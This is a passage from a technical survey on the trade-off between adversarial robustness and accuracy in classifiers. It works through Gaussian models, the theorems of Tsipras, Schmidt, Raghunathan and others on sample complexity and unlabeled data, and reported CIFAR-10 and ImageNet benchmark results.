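Allowing the classifier to fail on one in a million changes removes almost the entire penalty for robustness. If the budget and the length of μ stay fixed as the number of features d grows, the remaining penalty shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, while the worst-case penalty stays the same. The harmful changes are extremely rare, as expected from the earlier finding that random changes mostly cancel.

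Harmful directions are rare, so sensor noise or compression that resembled random draws from the ball would almost never hit one. This rarity offers no protection against an adversary who knows the weights, because they can compute a harmful direction directly.

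## Must a more robust classifier be less accurate?

In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, the best rule against an adversary made far more errors on unaltered inputs than the ordinary Bayes classifier. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, proved that every classifier faces this conflict in a similar model, even with unlimited training data. They suggested that the same conflict might explain why neural networks lose accuracy when trained to resist attacks. Several later papers dispute this explanation, though not the theorem.

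### One reliable feature and many weak ones

In their model, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is an independent draw from N(ηy, 1), with η of order 1/√d.

The paper's main example has p = 0.95, so x₁ alone gives 95% accuracy. With η = 3/√d and d = 10,000, the weak features are the same as in the running example and together give 99.87% accuracy.

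The model differs from the pure Gaussian one only in x₁, which is always +1 or −1. Because its magnitude is constant, you can't use it to tell when the sign is wrong. An adversary who can change each feature by less than 1 can't flip the sign of x₁, so a classifier that reads only that sign has accuracy p with or without the attack. With a strong Gaussian feature instead, accuracy would fall gradually as the adversary's budget grew. The earlier proof that the best robust classifier is linear relied on Gaussian features, so this model needs a different argument.

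### The limit on robust accuracy

The theorem applies to any classifier and to an ℓ∞ adversary with a budget ε of at least 2η. If the classifier's standard accuracy is at least 1 − δ, its robust accuracy is at most

pδ / (1 − p).

The proof considers a single attack. The adversary leaves x₁ alone and subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature, which, as in the pure Gaussian model, gives these features the distribution they have in the other class. The rest is bookkeeping:

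1. Let a be the classifier's error rate on unaltered inputs whose first feature is right, and b its error rate on those whose first feature is wrong, averaged over the two classes. Its standard error is pa + (1 − p)b.
2. Take an input of class +1 with x₁ = +1. After the attack, its weak features are those of class −1, so it looks exactly like an unaltered input of class −1 whose first feature is wrong. The classifier answers −1 to such inputs except when it errs. Averaged over the classes, its answer to the attacked input is therefore right only with probability b.
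3. By the same reasoning, an attacked input whose first feature is wrong looks like an unaltered input of the other class whose first feature is right. The classifier gets it right only with probability a.
4. Accuracy under this attack is therefore pb + (1 − p)a. Because p is at least one half, this is no more than p/(1 − p) times the standard error.

When x₁ matches the label with probability p = 0.95, a classifier can exceed 95% standard accuracy only by using the weak features to overrule x₁ on some inputs where x₁ is wrong. The adversary can make inputs where x₁ is right look like those inputs, and inputs where x₁ is right are 19 times as common. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can therefore have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% can have at most 76%. At 95% standard accuracy the limit is 95%, and the classifier that uses only x₁ reaches it.

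The proof assumes only that an adversary can make the weak features of each class look like those of the other. It doesn't use the normal distribution, the number of features or the amount of training data.

We can use the running example to see how close real rules come to the limit. We divide the sum of the 10,000 weak features by 100, which gives it a mean of 3 in the direction of the true class and a standard deviation of 1. We then add c times the sign of x₁ and classify by the sign of the total. The adversary can change each feature by up to 0.06.

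| Weight c on the first feature | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy | Theorem's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.87% | 0.1% | 2.6% |
| 0.49 (Bayes classifier) | 99.95% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 99.88% | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 2 | 99.2% | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 3 | 97.5% | 47.5% | 47.5% |
| 4 | 95.8% | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| First feature only | 95% | 95% | 95% |

At weights of 1 or more, the rules almost exactly reach the limit, so no other rule could be noticeably more robust at the same standard accuracy. Raising standard accuracy from 95% to 97.5% halves robust accuracy.

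The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends heavily on the condition ε ≥ 2η. With a budget of 0.03 instead of 0.06, the adversary can cancel the weak features but can't reverse them. The rule with weight 2 then has 99.2% standard accuracy and 93.0% robust accuracy, two points below the best possible 95%. The conflict disappears if p = 1, because x₁ is then a perfect and robust predictor of the label.

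Liu (2026), in *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms*, gives a more general formula for when the two goals conflict. With two classes, an answer is right after a change to the input if it was right and stayed the same, or if it was wrong and flipped. If A is the standard accuracy and S is the share of answers that stay the same, the accuracy after the change is AS + (1 − A)(1 − S). When S is below one half, raising the standard accuracy lowers the accuracy after the change. The formula assumes that right and wrong answers flip equally often. That may be roughly true of random noise, but an adversary has no reason to turn a wrong answer into a right one.

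### Why ordinary training finds the fragile rule

In this model, a rule that uses only one feature has 95% robust accuracy, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The second theorem of Tsipras and colleagues shows this for a soft-margin support vector machine, a linear classifier whose weights minimise the average of max(0, 1 − y·wᵀx) plus a penalty on the squared length of w. An input adds nothing to the average if y·wᵀx is at least 1, and otherwise adds the amount by which it falls short of 1.

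The theorem assumes that η is at least 4/√d, that p is at most 0.975, and that the penalty gives the weights a length of 1. It also assumes training on the true distribution, as if data were unlimited. Ordinary training then gives a standard accuracy above 99% but a robust accuracy below 1% against a budget of 2η or more. Training on attacked inputs instead gives accuracy p, both on unaltered inputs and against any budget below 1.

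To see where the conditions come from, suppose η = 4/√d. By symmetry, the classifier weights all the weak features equally, so they act as one combined feature with mean 4y and standard deviation 1. If the classifier gave this combined feature less weight than x₁, the feature would often fail to make up for x₁'s errors, and the average loss would exceed 0.016(1 − p). Ignoring x₁ gives a loss below 0.0004. That is lower whenever p is at most 0.975, so the trained classifier must then rely mainly on the weak features. The adversary moves the mean of the combined feature from 4y to −4y, which reverses nearly every answer.

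A classifier trained against the adversary drops the weak features, as soft thresholding did in the Gaussian model, because their mean η is smaller than the adversary's budget ε. Tsipras and colleagues chose the support vector machine and the figure 0.975 for convenience, and say the proof adapts easily to other methods such as logistic regression.

### How much accuracy trained networks lose

Tsipras and colleagues also trained neural networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs, with and without an adversary. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets the adversary change each value by up to 8.

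| Budget | Standard accuracy, ordinary training | Standard accuracy, adversarial training | Robust accuracy, ordinary training | Robust accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 92.2% | 89.6% | 1.0% | 69.9% |
| 4/255 | 92.2% | 86.5% | 0.1% | 57.8% |
| 8/255 | 92.2% | 79.6% | 0.0% | 41.9% |

At the largest budget, adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 12.6 points. Training on an equal mix of attacked and unaltered images recovered about five of those points but lowered robust accuracy by about four. The drop in standard accuracy was far smaller on the MNIST digits. With a budget of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the adversarially trained network was as accurate as the ordinary one (99.4% and 99.3%), and with a budget of 0.3 its accuracy was still 97.4%.

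A similar pattern appears among networks not trained to be robust. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones tended to be easier to fool. According to its fitted curve, the ℓ∞ change needed to fool a network falls by about two thirds as accuracy rises from 60% to 80%. The networks also differ in design, so accuracy may not be the cause.

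Robust accuracy has risen a lot since then. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports 70.69% at the 8/255 budget for a CIFAR-10 network by Wang and colleagues, and calls it state of the art. The figure comes from RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) lists that network fifth there, so the best figure is probably somewhat higher. The first-place network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024).

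Robust networks still have lower standard accuracy than ordinary ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared the two, though its CIFAR-10 selection omits the most robust networks on the leaderboard. At the 8/255 budget, the selected robust networks have robust accuracies from 27% to 64% and standard accuracies from 82% to 94%. The ordinary reference network for CIFAR-10 reaches 99.44%, about five points above the most accurate of them. Differences in design could explain part of such a gap, but a substantial gap remained when the robust and ordinary networks had the same architecture. On ImageNet, the robust network MeanSparse Swin-L has 78.8% standard accuracy and 62.1% robust accuracy.

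The exception is CIFAR-10 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where *VanillaBench* found that some robust networks match or exceed the ordinary reference's accuracy. Whether robustness reduces accuracy therefore depends on the attack as well as the images.

These results use AutoAttack, a combination of attacks that *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) calls the most widely trusted test of robustness, so the improvement since 2018 is unlikely to come from easier tests. The same paper proposes a defence that modestly lowers standard accuracy, which it describes as a common trade-off in adversarial training.

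Robust networks in 2026 can be both more accurate and more robust than those of 2018, so much of the early loss of accuracy came from the methods of the time. The remaining gap could still be inherent, meaning that no robust classifier could be as accurate as the best ordinary one.

### Are the classes far enough apart?

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue that the trade-off is not inherent, because images of different classes are far apart. They measured the ℓ∞ distance from each image to the nearest image of another class, with pixel values scaled to between 0 and 1.

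| Collection | Usual budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Excluding a handful of duplicated or very noisy images from the last two datasets leaves all the distances at more than twice the usual perturbation budget.

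If any two inputs of different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust to changes of up to r. Assigning each input to the class with the nearest member achieves this, because a changed input is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other. Yang and colleagues also show that such a classifier can be built from a function whose output changes slowly around each input.

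They point out that the model of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't meet this condition, because its first feature is sometimes wrong and its normal distributions overlap everywhere. They also stress that the theorem needs a budget of at least 2η, the full distance between the class means of each weak feature, while the usual budgets for images are much smaller than the distance between classes.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge a weak point in their argument, which is that they measured samples of images, while the theorem concerns every image that could occur. Samples can look well separated even when the distributions overlap, as with the earlier limit from optimal transport. If we draw 10,000 inputs from each class of the running example, the closest pair from opposite classes is about 4.4 apart in ℓ∞ distance, yet no classifier can do better than chance against changes of 0.03.

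Human vision is better evidence that an accurate and robust classifier exists. People recognise objects well, even when the pixels are changed slightly. Tsipras and colleagues reply that networks are more accurate than people on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore. If so, people are robust because they have given up some accuracy, and their example doesn't show that a classifier can have both.

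A robust classifier may also exist but be impossible to learn. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) describes a family of problems where some classifier has 100% robust accuracy and a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy is easy to learn. It argues that a learner still may not be able to find the robust classifier from the data.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the difficulty lies in learning. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 43.5% of attacked test images. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training so that it relies less on details of the training images. On SVHN, dropout raised one robust method's standard accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2% and its robust accuracy from 51.4% to 55.2%. The ordinary network with dropout had 96.7% standard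 accuracy, so most of the gap in standard accuracy had closed. On CIFAR-10, dropout helped some methods, but every robust network remained at least seven percentage points less accurate than the ordinary one.

Yang and colleagues weaken the case that the trade-off is inherent in images, because the class overlap the theorem relies on doesn't show up in image collections. They don't rule out an inherent trade-off, because classes can overlap even when the samples are far apart.

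### Is the cost due to too little data?

A robust classifier may also be less accurate because it generalizes less well from its training data, even when the distribution allows a classifier to be both accurate and robust. Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with an adversarially trained one. Both classified all the unaltered training images correctly, and the adversarially trained network was flexible enough to classify all the attacked training images correctly too. On unaltered test images, however, it scored 87.3%, compared with 95.2% for the ordinary network.

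They constructed a simple problem in which this happens even though the true function is perfectly robust. The input is a single number, and the correct output is a staircase function of it. Nearly all inputs fall at the middle of a step, and a straight line passes through all the midpoints. Ordinary training fits this line and makes small errors. Robust training must also give the right output slightly to either side of each training point, so it has to learn the flat steps. With 40 examples, it gets many steps wrong because no training data falls on them. Once there are 25,000 examples, the data covers every step, and robust training is more accurate than ordinary training.

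Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, show how even correct extra data can do harm. In their example, they fit a linear function of three features by choosing the shortest weight vector that matches the data exactly. Suppose the true weights on the first two features are 1 and 0, and the only training example determines just the weight on the third. The fitted weights on the first two are then both 0.

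If we now add a correctly labelled example in which the first two features are 1 and the third is 0, the first two weights must add up to 1, and the shortest fit makes each ½. The error in the first weight falls from 1 to ½, but the error in the second rises from 0 to ½. If the two features are uncorrelated and their average squares are λ₁ and λ₂, the average squared error of the predictions changes from λ₁ to (λ₁ + λ₂)/4. The extra example therefore makes predictions worse whenever λ₂ is more than three times λ₁.

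If the loss of accuracy comes from having too little data, more data should reduce it, even without labels. Robust self-training trains an ordinary classifier, uses it to label extra images, and then trains a robust classifier on all the images. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, this method is never less accurate than ordinary training, and its robust error equals its standard error. They then tried it on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 extra images and perturbations of up to 8/255.

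| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, with extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Adversarial, with extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

For a fair comparison, the robust and standard networks must be trained on the same images. The robust network was then 7.9 points less accurate without the extra images and 4.6 points less accurate with them, so at least part of the loss of accuracy is not inherent. Training for robustness to rotations and shifts of the image raised standard accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%, and to 95.8% with the extra images.

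The evidence on sample size is mixed. In both papers, the accuracy gap on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and Raghunathan and colleagues infer that it would vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues found nearly the opposite. Adversarial training improved standard accuracy when they used few examples, especially on MNIST, and reduced it when they used the whole training set. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the adversarially trained network was more accurate on MNIST, and they attribute the disagreement to how the networks were initialised.

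The two patterns might be parts of one curve. The 2020 paper cites concurrent work by Min and colleagues, who proved that in one setting with a weak adversary, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. With a strong adversary, whose changes can alter the correct answer, the gap remains even with unlimited data. The model of Tsipras and colleagues resembles the strong-adversary case, since a change of 2η turns the weak evidence for one class into evidence for the other. The finite-data account applies only if attacks on images leave the correct answer unchanged.

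### Is the classifier too simple?

*Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) proposes that robust classifiers exist but must be more complex than ordinary ones. Its first example is close to the weak-feature model. Each feature equals the label y with probability 0.51 and −y otherwise. With 10,000 features, their sum averages 200 in the direction of the true class with a standard deviation of 100, so its sign is right 97.7% of the time. An adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can shift the sum by 5,000. Every linear classifier does badly against this adversary. Among those that add up some of the features, using more features improves standard accuracy but reduces robust accuracy.

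A nonlinear rule avoids this apparent case of the trade-off described by Tsipras and colleagues. Rounding each feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 before adding them up undoes the attack completely, so robust accuracy is also 97.7%.

Rounding works in Nakkiran's example because each feature's two possible values are separated by a gap that a small change can't cross. Gaussian features have no such gap. In the running example, rounding each feature to +1 or −1 gives the majority rule from earlier, and changes of 0.06 lower its accuracy from 99.2% to 0.8%. Nakkiran's example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, but it shows that a feature can be a weak predictor without being fragile.

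His second example makes the robust classifier far more complex. The input contains a string of random bits, and the label is an extremely hard function of those bits to compute. One additional feature gives the label directly, but its signal is so weak that the adversary can erase it. An ordinary classifier reads that feature and is always right. A robust classifier has to compute the hard function, which takes time exponential in the number of bits. In practice, everyone would observe a trade-off, even though the distribution permits a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

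If Nakkiran is right, the trade-off comes from today's classifiers and not from the task. The main evidence against this is that adversarially trained networks can fit all their attacked training images, which Raghunathan and colleagues take as a sign that the networks are complex enough. That evidence is limited, because a network can memorise its training images without being able to represent a rule that is robust on new ones. The leaderboard in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* suggests that size only partly explains a network's rank. The first-place network is deeper than the fifth, but a much smaller network is ninth, and another with the same architecture as the fifth is 43rd.

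## What does it take to learn a robust classifier?

In the Gaussian model, the best robust rule is linear and easy to compute given μ. But a learner has to estimate μ from examples, and an adversary can exploit estimation errors that would hardly matter on unaltered inputs.

### One example for accuracy, many for robustness

Schmidt and colleagues analyzed how much more data robust learning needs in their version of the model, where μ has length √d (so a typical feature's mean is about 1 in magnitude) and the noise σ grows like d^(1/4). For example, with a million features whose means are +1 or −1 in an unknown pattern and whose noise has standard deviation 20, one feature alone gives 52% accuracy.

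Suppose the learner sees a single labelled example and uses it as the weight vector, flipping its sign if the label is −1. The weights are nearly all noise, and the cosine of the angle between them and μ is only about 0.05. But μ has length 1,000, so the signal along the weight vector is still 50. The noise in that direction has standard deviation 20, so the accuracy is Φ(2.5), or 99.4%.

The earlier formula for estimated means gives a standard accuracy of Φ(√d·cosine/σ) after n examples, where the cosine is approximately 1/√(1 + σ²/n). With one example, this is about Φ(√d/σ²), which stays constant as d grows if σ grows like d^(1/4).

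Now let an adversary change each feature by up to ε. The attack takes ε‖w‖₁ off the score, and ‖w‖₁ is at most √d·‖w‖₂, so the robust accuracy is at least

Φ(√d·(cosine − ε)/σ).

This guarantee beats chance only when the cosine exceeds ε, however many features there are. Reaching that cosine takes about ε²σ² examples for small ε, which is of order ε²√d because σ² grows like √d. Schmidt and colleagues prove that 64ε²√d examples bring the robust error to 1% when the noise σ is at most d^(1/4)/32 and the budget ε is at most 1/4. One example is enough when the budget is below d^(−1/4)/4.

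In the example with a million features, a budget of 0.25 is barely 1% of the noise in a feature.

| Training examples | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.4% | below 0.01% |
| 10 | above 99.99% | 1.5% |
| 20 | above 99.99% | 82% |
| 26 | above 99.99% | 99.1% |

If we raise the number of features to 100 million and scale the noise to match, one training example is still enough for 99.4% standard accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy to pass 50% rises from about 17 to about 166.

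### Why no algorithm can avoid the cost

Schmidt and colleagues show that no algorithm can learn a robust classifier from far fewer examples than simple averaging needs. This holds even for nonlinear algorithms with unlimited computing power.

1. Draw each mean at random from a standard normal distribution. After n examples, the learner's best guess at μ is the average of the examples, shrunk by the factor n/(n + σ²).
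2. Given those examples, a new input of class +1 has a normal distribution centred at the guess, and one of class −1 has the same distribution centred at minus the guess.
3. The adversary subtracts the guess from inputs of class +1 and adds it to inputs of class −1. Both classes now look identical to the learner, so every rule is wrong half the time.
4. The budget permits this if no coordinate of the guess exceeds ε. The coordinates have standard deviation √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d of them is about √(2 log d) times that. The attack therefore works while n is below roughly ε²σ²/(2 log d), which is of order ε²√d/log d.

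The adversary here only has to cancel the part of the true signal that the learner has found. In the example, the true means are about 1, far above the budget of 0.25, so someone who knew μ could build a classifier that almost never failed under attack.

The upper and lower bounds differ by a logarithmic factor, which matters at realistic sizes. With a million features and normally distributed means, the lower bound guarantees a robust error of at least about 29% after one example, but after two examples the guaranteed error is almost zero. The lower bound is therefore better evidence for how the number of examples needed grows than for how many any particular problem needs.

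The lower bound is also an average over random signal vectors. Schmidt and colleagues point out that an algorithm with prior information about the right μ could beat it, and that real images may be less noisy than the model. But their experiments suggest that robust learning needs more data outside the model too. On the SVHN house numbers, where they had more than 600,000 training images, standard accuracy stopped improving with far fewer images than robust accuracy did.

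### Binary features and thresholding

The number of extra training examples that robustness requires depends on the form of the data as well as on how weak the features are. Schmidt and colleagues show this with a second model, in which every feature is +1 or −1. The two classes have opposite patterns of signs, and each feature matches its class's pattern with probability ½ + τ, where τ is of order d^(−1/4).

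One training example is again enough for high standard accuracy. With 10,000 features and τ = 0.1, a new input of the same class agrees with the example on about 5,200 features, which is 200 more than half. The standard deviation is about 50, so the classifier can tell the classes apart by counting agreements, with a margin of about four standard deviations.

A linear score built from that one example averages 400, and an adversary can cancel that average by moving every feature by 0.04. Schmidt and colleagues prove that when an adversary can move each feature by up to ε, any algorithm that outputs a linear classifier needs on the order of ε²d/log d examples to do much better than chance under attack. This bound applies when ε is below 3τ, and no linear classifier is robust beyond that limit. When ε is near 3τ, the requirement is again about √d, up to a logarithmic factor.

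With thresholding, learning a robust classifier takes no extra training examples. As in Nakkiran's example, thresholding undoes any change smaller than 1, so the classifier learned from one training example is equally accurate with and without an attack.

The prediction held on the MNIST digits, whose pixels are mostly black or white. Schmidt and colleagues replaced a network's first layer with a fixed thresholding layer, after which it needed significantly fewer images to become robust. The new layer could only reduce what the network could represent, so the gain came from building in the fact that the pixels are mostly black or white. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, which are not close to binary, thresholding made no significant difference.

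### How fast the remaining error falls

Averaging the examples also has a weakness that more data cannot fix. With more data, the average tends to μ, so the classifier tends to the ordinary Bayes classifier, which may be far from the best robust rule. In the earlier example with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones, its robust accuracy would approach 8% under a budget of 0.06, although 97.4% is possible.

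Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, remove this flaw by estimating the robust Bayes classifier directly. Their method estimates the mean and covariance, computes the adversary's best shift as if these estimates were exact, and uses the weights that are best after that shift. It works for the same convex budgets as Bhagoji and colleagues' earlier theorem.

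They express the difficulty of a problem through its adversarial signal-to-noise ratio,

r = 2√(mᵀΣ⁻¹m),

where m is what remains of μ after the adversary's best shift. The robust Bayes error is 1 − Φ(r/2), so problems with the same r are equally hard for someone who knows the distribution. For someone who has to learn it, the excess error (the amount by which a classifier's robust error exceeds the robust Bayes error) is of order

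e^(−r²/8)·d/n.

The exponential factor comes from the height of the normal density at r/2, which measures how many inputs lie close to the decision boundary. Small errors in the weights change the classification of only those inputs. Dan and colleagues prove that their method achieves this rate and that no method can improve on it by more than lower-order terms in r.

The proof of the lower bound uses the adversary's shift again, to show that learning a robust classifier is at least as hard as learning an ordinary one when the centres are m and −m. Statisticians already had a bound for that ordinary problem.

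The formula also gives how many times more examples robust learning needs for a particular μ. In the running example (10,000 features with mean 0.03 and noise 1), an ℓ2 attack of length 1 lowers r from 6 to 4 and multiplies the rate by e^2.5, about 12, so reaching the same excess error takes about 12 times as many examples. When both the signal and the allowed perturbation are large, this factor can be exponential in the number of features.

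The two results describe different stages of learning. Schmidt and colleagues ask when a learner first becomes robust, in a setting where the best possible error is almost zero. Dan and colleagues describe how the last part of the error vanishes once n is large enough to estimate the covariance. Estimating the covariance takes more examples than features unless the learner knows something about its structure.

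### Inputs without labels

Collecting √d times as many examples is expensive mainly because someone has to label them. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that the extra examples need no labels in the model of Schmidt and colleagues.

Their method is a simple version of the self-training described earlier. The learner multiplies each unlabelled input by the label (±1) that the first classifier guesses, then averages the results. If a fraction p of the guesses is right, the average is close to (2p − 1)μ plus noise. Wrong guesses make the signal smaller but barely change its direction, and the noise shrinks with more inputs.

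In the example with a million features, a classifier built from one labelled example can label 30 more inputs with 99.4% accuracy. Averaging those 30 inputs gives a classifier with a robust accuracy of about 99%, even if one of the guessed labels is wrong.

In the general theorem, n₀ is a number of labelled examples that gives a standard error of at most one third. Supervised learning needs about n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) labelled examples for robustness. Self-training needs n₀ labelled examples and a constant multiple of n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) unlabelled ones. The proven constant is 288, compared with 4 for the supervised method, so the theorem gives the right growth rate but not a small total. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives a similar result in the same model, with a number of unlabelled inputs of order ε²√d.

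Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, give a more general reason. They split the robust error into a part that measures accuracy and a part that measures whether the answer stays the same under attack. Measuring the second part doesn't require knowing the right answer.

Self-training needs more unlabelled data when some of the inputs are irrelevant. If only a fraction α of them contains any signal, the learner needs 1/α times as many relevant inputs, and so 1/α² times as many inputs in total. When half are irrelevant, it needs four times as many.

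In the cleanest test outside the Gaussian model, Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 extra SVHN images. Self-training on them raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, and restoring the true labels added at most one more point. On CIFAR-10, 500,000 extra images helped them reach 62.5% robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255, about five points above the best earlier result they compared with.

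### When more data widens the gap

More data improves a robust classifier in all of these results, but the gap between it and the ordinary classifier on unaltered inputs can grow at first and may never close. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) derives when this happens in the Gaussian model.

Suppose we train a linear classifier to maximize the average of y·wᵀx, with each weight limited to a fixed range, say −1 to 1. Ordinary training then gives every feature a weight of +1 or −1, matching the sign of its estimated mean. Adversarial training does the same for features whose estimated mean exceeds ε in absolute value and gives the others zero weight.

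With little data, most of the estimates are noisy enough to exceed ε, and the two classifiers are nearly the same. As data accumulates, the estimates settle near the true mean η. If η is above ε, adversarial training drops some useful features at first but eventually keeps them all. If η is below ε, it eventually drops them all.

For the running example, the table gives the difference between the two classifiers' average scores on unaltered inputs, as a share of the highest possible average score.

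| Training examples | Gap when ε = 0.02 | Gap when ε = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 84% |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

At the smaller budget, the gap peaks at about 21% with roughly 4,400 examples. Chen and colleagues prove that, when all the means are equal, the gap keeps growing at least until n reaches 2(σ/η)²·log(1/(1 − ε/η)). This number grows without limit as ε approaches η, so a learner might never collect enough data to see the gap shrink.

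However, this gap is in the loss, and a worse loss doesn't always mean lower accuracy. With 1,000 examples and a budget of 0.02, the adversarially trained classifier has a worse average score but higher standard accuracy, 98.0% against 97.6%, because dropping features with small estimates removes many whose estimated sign is wrong. Even where the gap in the loss peaks, accuracy differs by only about 0.3 points.

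At the larger budget, the robustly trained classifier does lose accuracy on unaltered inputs, falling from 88% with 10,000 examples to 53% with 100,000. But no classifier can resist that adversary, so the training loses accuracy in pursuit of robustness that is impossible to achieve. A follow-up, *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020), finds that more data can help a robust model's performance on unaltered inputs, hurt it, or help, hurt and then help again.

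### Adversarial training as a penalty

For a linear classifier, adversarial training has an exact shortcut. As shown earlier, the worst attack lowers the score by ε‖w‖₁ under an ℓ∞ budget and by ε‖w‖₂ under an ℓ2 budget. If we write ‖w‖\* for whichever norm applies (the dual norm of the attack), training on attacked inputs means minimising the average of

loss(y·wᵀx − ε‖w‖\*),

which builds in a penalty on the dual norm of the weights.

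Kumano shows that robust classification under an ℓ2 attack is the same as ordinary classification with an ℓ2 penalty of the right size. The robust Bayes classifier minimises half the variance of the score, minus the score's average, plus (τ/2)‖w‖₂², where τ rises with the attack budget. Without the last term, this would be the ordinary Bayes classifier.

When data is scarce, the penalty built into adversarial training can be much too small. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) derived the exact limiting standard and robust accuracy of adversarially trained linear classifiers on two-class Gaussian data. They let n and d grow together at a fixed ratio, so that estimation error never vanishes, and found that the effect of adversarial training depends strongly on the amount of data and the form of the attack.

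In a simple case, we train with the score itself as the objective, limit the Euclidean length of w, and add an extra penalty κ‖w‖₁. The solution soft-thresholds the estimated means by ε + κ. We can then compute both accuracies by averaging over the noise in the estimates.

Suppose there are 10,000 features, of which 100 are useful with mean 0.3, the noise is 1, the budget is 0.06 and there are 100 training examples.

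| Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81% | below 0.01% |
| Adversarial | 87% | 1.3% |
| Adversarial, κ = 0.14 | 97% | 82% |
| Adversarial, κ = 0.21 | 96% | 90% |
| Adversarial, κ = 0.24 | 95% | 89% |
| Best possible with μ known | 99.87% | 99.2% |

Adversarial training alone barely helps because the estimates have a standard error of 0.1, which is larger than the budget. Most useless features keep some weight after thresholding at 0.06, and they account for 93% of ‖w‖₁. The attack then lowers the score by about 21, when the average score is only 7. The extra ℓ1 penalty removes the weights on these useless features. An extra ℓ2 penalty would not change the classifier's predictions here, because it shrinks all the weights in proportion.

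Some of this gain comes from ordinary feature selection, which would help even without an adversary. But the extra penalty improves standard accuracy by about 10 points and robust accuracy by almost 90, because every unnecessary weight does additional harm under attack. If all 10,000 features are useful, as in the running example, there are no useless weights to remove, so the extra penalty barely helps.

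Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) derived exact limits for a range of attacks and penalties in *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training*. They found that when data is scarce, the choice of penalty matters more as the attack budget grows.

### Which features gradient training picks

These calculations solve for the best weights directly. Neural networks instead learn their weights through many small steps of gradient descent on the loss, and the path those steps take can determine which features the networks end up using.

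For a linear classifier starting from zero, the first training step is proportional to the average of y·x, which makes each weight proportional to its feature's estimated mean. With one strong feature of mean 2 and 10,000 weak ones of mean 0.03, the strong feature gets by far the largest weight. But the weak features together contribute more than twice as much to the average score, so ordinary training relies on them from the beginning.

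Adversarial training changes the first steps. The penalty pushes each weight towards zero with a constant force proportional to ε, while the data pushes it away from zero with a force proportional to the feature's mean. If the mean is below ε, the weight stays at zero, however many such features there are.

In a network, the outcome also depends on the nonlinearity. Suppose a network applies the same filter to many patches of an image and adds the outputs, and each output grows like the q-th power of the filter's response when the response is small. The filter learns a feature at a rate proportional to the feature's strength to the power q, summed over the patches that contain it. Suppose one feature has strength 1 and appears in a single patch, while another has strength 0.1 and appears in 1,000 patches. From the same starting point, the filter learns the weak feature ten times as fast as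 the strong one at q = 2. At q = 3 it learns both at the same rate, and at q = 4 it learns the strong feature ten times as fast.

Li and Li (2025), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, analyse this kind of competition in a two-layer convolutional network. Their data contains robust features, which are strong but sparse, and non-robust features, which are weak but dense. They prove that ordinary gradient training mainly learns the non-robust features, so an attack in the direction opposite to those features defeats the network. Training on attacked inputs strengthens the robust features and suppresses the non-robust ones. They report supporting experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

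The proof extends the linear analysis to a network that must learn its own filters. It relies on assumptions about how common and how strong the two kinds of feature are. These matter because, given the rates above, ordinary training could favour the strong features instead if they were somewhat more common or the nonlinearity were steeper.

### A transformer that learns robust rules from clean examples

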